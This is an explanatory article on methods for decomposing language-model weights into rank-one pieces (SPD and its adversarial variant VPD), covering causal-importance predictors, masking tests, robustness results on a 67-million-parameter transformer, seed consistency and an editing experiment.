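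An engineer can choose which parameters to use once per prompt instead of for every token. In *Just-in-time Pruning of Large Prompted Language Models*, Bareiß (2024) removed parts of GPT-2-XL and Mistral-7B just before they processed a prompt and put them back afterwards. To find out which parts the prompt needed, Bareiß had the model generate its own examples of the task. The pruning cut computation by up to 46% without loss of accuracy.

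For a given input, each of these predictors has to be right about only one combination of parameters, the one it skips. Finding out which parameters the network uses on that input requires a stricter test.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a method, SPD, that learns how to divide the weights as well as which pieces each input needs. It writes each weight matrix as a sum,

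W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

Each piece UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input points in the direction V and outputs that multiple of U. In the two-weight example, one piece responds to the direction (1, 1) and the other to (1, −1). A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, because networks sometimes fit more computations into a layer than it has neurons.

A second network, trained together with the pieces, predicts each piece's causal importance g on each input. A value of 1 means that removing the piece, even partly, would change the output. A value of 0 means that an experimenter can remove any fraction of it. Each training step works as follows:

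1. Run the original network on an input and record its output.
2. Predict g for every piece.
3. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for every piece, and multiply the piece by the mask m = g + (1 − g)r.
4. Run the network with the masked pieces and measure how far its output is from the original output.
5. Adjust the pieces and the predictor to reduce this difference, the mismatch between the pieces' sum and the original weights, and the total predicted importance.

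If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays intact. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from 0 to 1. With g at 0.4 and r at 0.5, the mask is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The predictor learns without being given the correct importances, because each training step tests its predictions by ablation. If it predicts too low a value for a piece that the input needs, step 4 damages the output. If it predicts 1 for everything, the output stays correct but the penalty on total importance is high.

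SPD avoids two problems with an earlier method, APD, which made every piece as large as the whole network and required the user to guess how many pieces an input would need. Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms. A tiny predictor for each piece was enough to predict whether an input needed it, using only how strongly the current activations matched the piece's direction V. The researchers expected real models to need predictors with access to more information.

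### Why every permitted combination must be harmless

A simpler test, which removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once and checks the output, would be too easy to pass. If x is the list of activations entering a matrix W, the rank-one matrix (Wx)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to exactly the same output as W. Someone could construct such a piece for every training example, give it an importance of 1 on that example and 0 on all others, and add a leftover piece so that the sum equals W. Each training example would then need just one piece per matrix.

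*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a decomposition of this kind as a giant lookup table. Such a decomposition reproduces the output on every training example but explains nothing about how the network works. SPD's masks reveal this problem because they leave the pieces for other examples partly switched on, and those pieces disturb the output.

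The stricter test also handles parts whose contributions cancel. If two parts contribute +3 and −3, random masks r₁ and r₂ change the output by 3(r₁ − r₂), so the predictor has to mark both as important. This is reasonable because the network uses both on that input.

The main benefit is that researchers can combine explanations. Suppose one prompt needs the pieces in set A and another needs those in set B. If every combination that includes A preserves the first output, and every combination that includes B preserves the second, then keeping A and B together preserves both. A researcher could start with single prompts, move on to a whole task, and eventually cover everything the network does. With the lookup table, combining the pieces for two prompts could spoil both outputs.

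An importance of 0 doesn't mean that a piece is strictly unused. If two pieces are duplicates, the predictor can give one an importance of 1 and the other 0, because the masks never remove the first.

Random masks can also miss rare but severe failures. If the predictor wrongly gave both cancelling pieces an importance of 0, the squared error would average 1.5 under random masks but reach 9 if a mask kept one and removed the other. With thousands of pieces, random masks are very unlikely to produce the worst combination.

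### Adversarial parameter decomposition

When Bushnaq and colleagues applied training with random masks to language models, they found permitted masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their new method, VPD, therefore adds adversarial ablation, in which an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the r values to damage the output as much as possible, and training adjusts the pieces and the predictor to limit that damage. VPD also penalizes pieces that are important on many inputs, which favors splitting a piece with two unrelated functions into two.

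VPD was applied to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. About 28 million of the parameters are outside the tables that convert between tokens and activations, and VPD split the 24 matrices that contain most of those 28 million into pieces. It started with 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were still live at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. At each position in a text, an average of 205 pieces had an importance above 0.

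That is about 8.5 pieces per matrix, although each matrix could need up to 768 if the network used all its directions at once. The 205 pieces contain at most 790,000 numbers, or less than 3% of 28 million. The number of pieces in use per position was 45 in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the fourth.

The table shows how well the network predicted new text under different masks. The last column gives the share of its original training that the unmodified network had completed when it had the same loss.

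| What the masks keep | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with g above 0, in full | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each piece multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with g above 0.5, in full | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The predictor identifies most of what matters, but the pieces it marks as idle still have some effect. Keeping only pieces with an importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.22 compared with keeping every piece. Each idle piece may have a tiny effect, but more than 9,700 of the live pieces are idle at a typical position. Random masks do less harm because they leave these pieces at half strength on average. Using the importances themselves as masks raises perplexity by about a third, from 15.0 to 19.9.

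Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding the masks that remove every idle piece to VPD's training would make the reconstruction with those masks almost perfect. They left them out because the network could then cheat, much as the lookup table does, and this makes the loss of 2.99 more informative.

The method did much worse when the optimizer had more steps to find a harmful mask. The table shows the KL divergence from the original network's predictions.

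| Optimizer steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked network was therefore much worse than random guessing, even though the optimizer could weaken only pieces that the predictor rated as at least partly removable.

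### A circuit that fails under adversarial masks

One of Bushnaq and colleagues' case studies shows how adversarial masks can change the explanation of a single prediction. After the text "< u , v", the network gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers searched for a small set of pieces that would still predict the bracket. When the search simply removed the other pieces, it found a set of 14.

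This set failed completely when they applied adversarial masks to the rest of the network. A search that used adversarial masks from the start kept 162 pieces for the same bracket after "< u". In a forum post about the work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers conclude that adversarial ablation was important for finding the right pieces and that the result casts some doubt on other subnetworks.

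The 14 pieces did include some that matter. Removing two of them from the complete network lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046, and other closing symbols became more likely than the bracket. But the set left out most of the computation. It resembles the circuits in weight-sparse transformers that passed a mean-ablation test but didn't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

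### How much robustness to require

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to preserve the network's output under every possible mask. If a network fits more circuits into a layer than it has neurons, each idle circuit adds a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.001 at random. Most of the noise cancels, leaving a total of about 0.1. If an optimizer picks a mask that removes only the circuits that subtract, the total rises to about 5. It seems wrong to call all 10,000 circuits important because of a mask chosen only to increase the noise.

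To prevent this, they require the optimizer to use the same r for a given piece on every example in a batch when they evaluate the decomposition. The noise has different signs on different examples, so a mask tuned to one example would leave a total of only about 0.07 on the next. With this limit, the optimizer should succeed only if it finds a flaw that affects many inputs.

The argument is sound, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the result at 160 steps, because that test already used shared r values for a batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens each. A single set of r values that raised the average divergence to 25.3 across the batch probably exploited something that many inputs have in common. By Bushnaq and colleagues' standard, this looks like a systematic flaw in the decomposition. They also expect substantially better robustness to be achievable.

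One suggestion is to judge a decomposition by the ablations that people would realistically want to make. An engineer who removes the pieces related to biology, for example, is unlikely to hit on a disastrous combination. This standard is reasonable if she chooses the pieces by their meaning, but if she uses an optimizer to choose them, the optimizer might exploit the same weaknesses as an adversarial search without her intending it.

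Combining explanations requires robustness specifically to masks that keep the pieces needed on several different prompts. Researchers could test this directly by combining the pieces for two prompts, checking both outputs, and repeating the test with ten prompts and then a thousand. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest concentrating the adversarial search on such combinations, but acknowledge that it isn't yet clear whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations this way.

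### Whether the pieces are the right ones

Even a robust decomposition might not be unique. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds and compared each piece with its closest match in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 means that two pieces point in the same direction. Before training it was 0.01, so the runs agreed far more than chance would explain, but they didn't find the same pieces. The U and V directions matched better when compared separately, at 0.48 and 0.52.

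Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network might have many equally good decompositions. That would fit the earlier argument about degeneracy. Still, a list of the 205 pieces needed at some position is specific to one decomposition, and another run could produce a different list.

VPD separates pieces by when the network needs them, so if two circuits are always needed together, the importance penalty does not favor keeping them apart. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expects VPD to have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer that the network uses at every position.

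Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether the pieces are useful for editing a network, not only for ablation. They chose a piece that was important mainly after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output so that the network would complete the emoticon with an "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA adapters trained to make the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better overall. One trained on only 10 examples caused fewer side effects on the surrounding words but did worse on the rest of the dataset. They admit they picked an easy case, in which a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. The result shows that an importance prediction can guide an edit, but not that it usually would.

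### What the predictor needs to know

VPD's predictor receives the activations entering all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers for each position, and returns an importance for each of the 38,912 pieces. The network therefore has to process the text in full before the predictor can start. The predictor also combines information from the whole passage, so the importances it predicts for the tenth word can depend on the eleventh.

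Its size follows from the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, ignoring a few small terms.

| Part of the predictor | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Eight transformer layers | 8 × (4 × 2,048² + 2 × 2,048 × 8,192) | 403 million |
| Output layer | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

VPD's predictor has about eight times as many parameters as the 67-million-parameter network it analyses. Running both takes far more computation than running the original alone, so VPD can't speed up a model the way contextual sparsity does. A contextual-sparsity predictor has to be small and choose which calculations to skip before the model would run them.

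VPD still predicts importances before any ablation on a new text, using only how the intact network processes that text. Testing each live piece separately on the text would take 9,972 runs and still wouldn't cover combinations of pieces. The predictor estimates all the importances in one run, after 400,000 training steps in which it learned from the effects of ablations on other texts.
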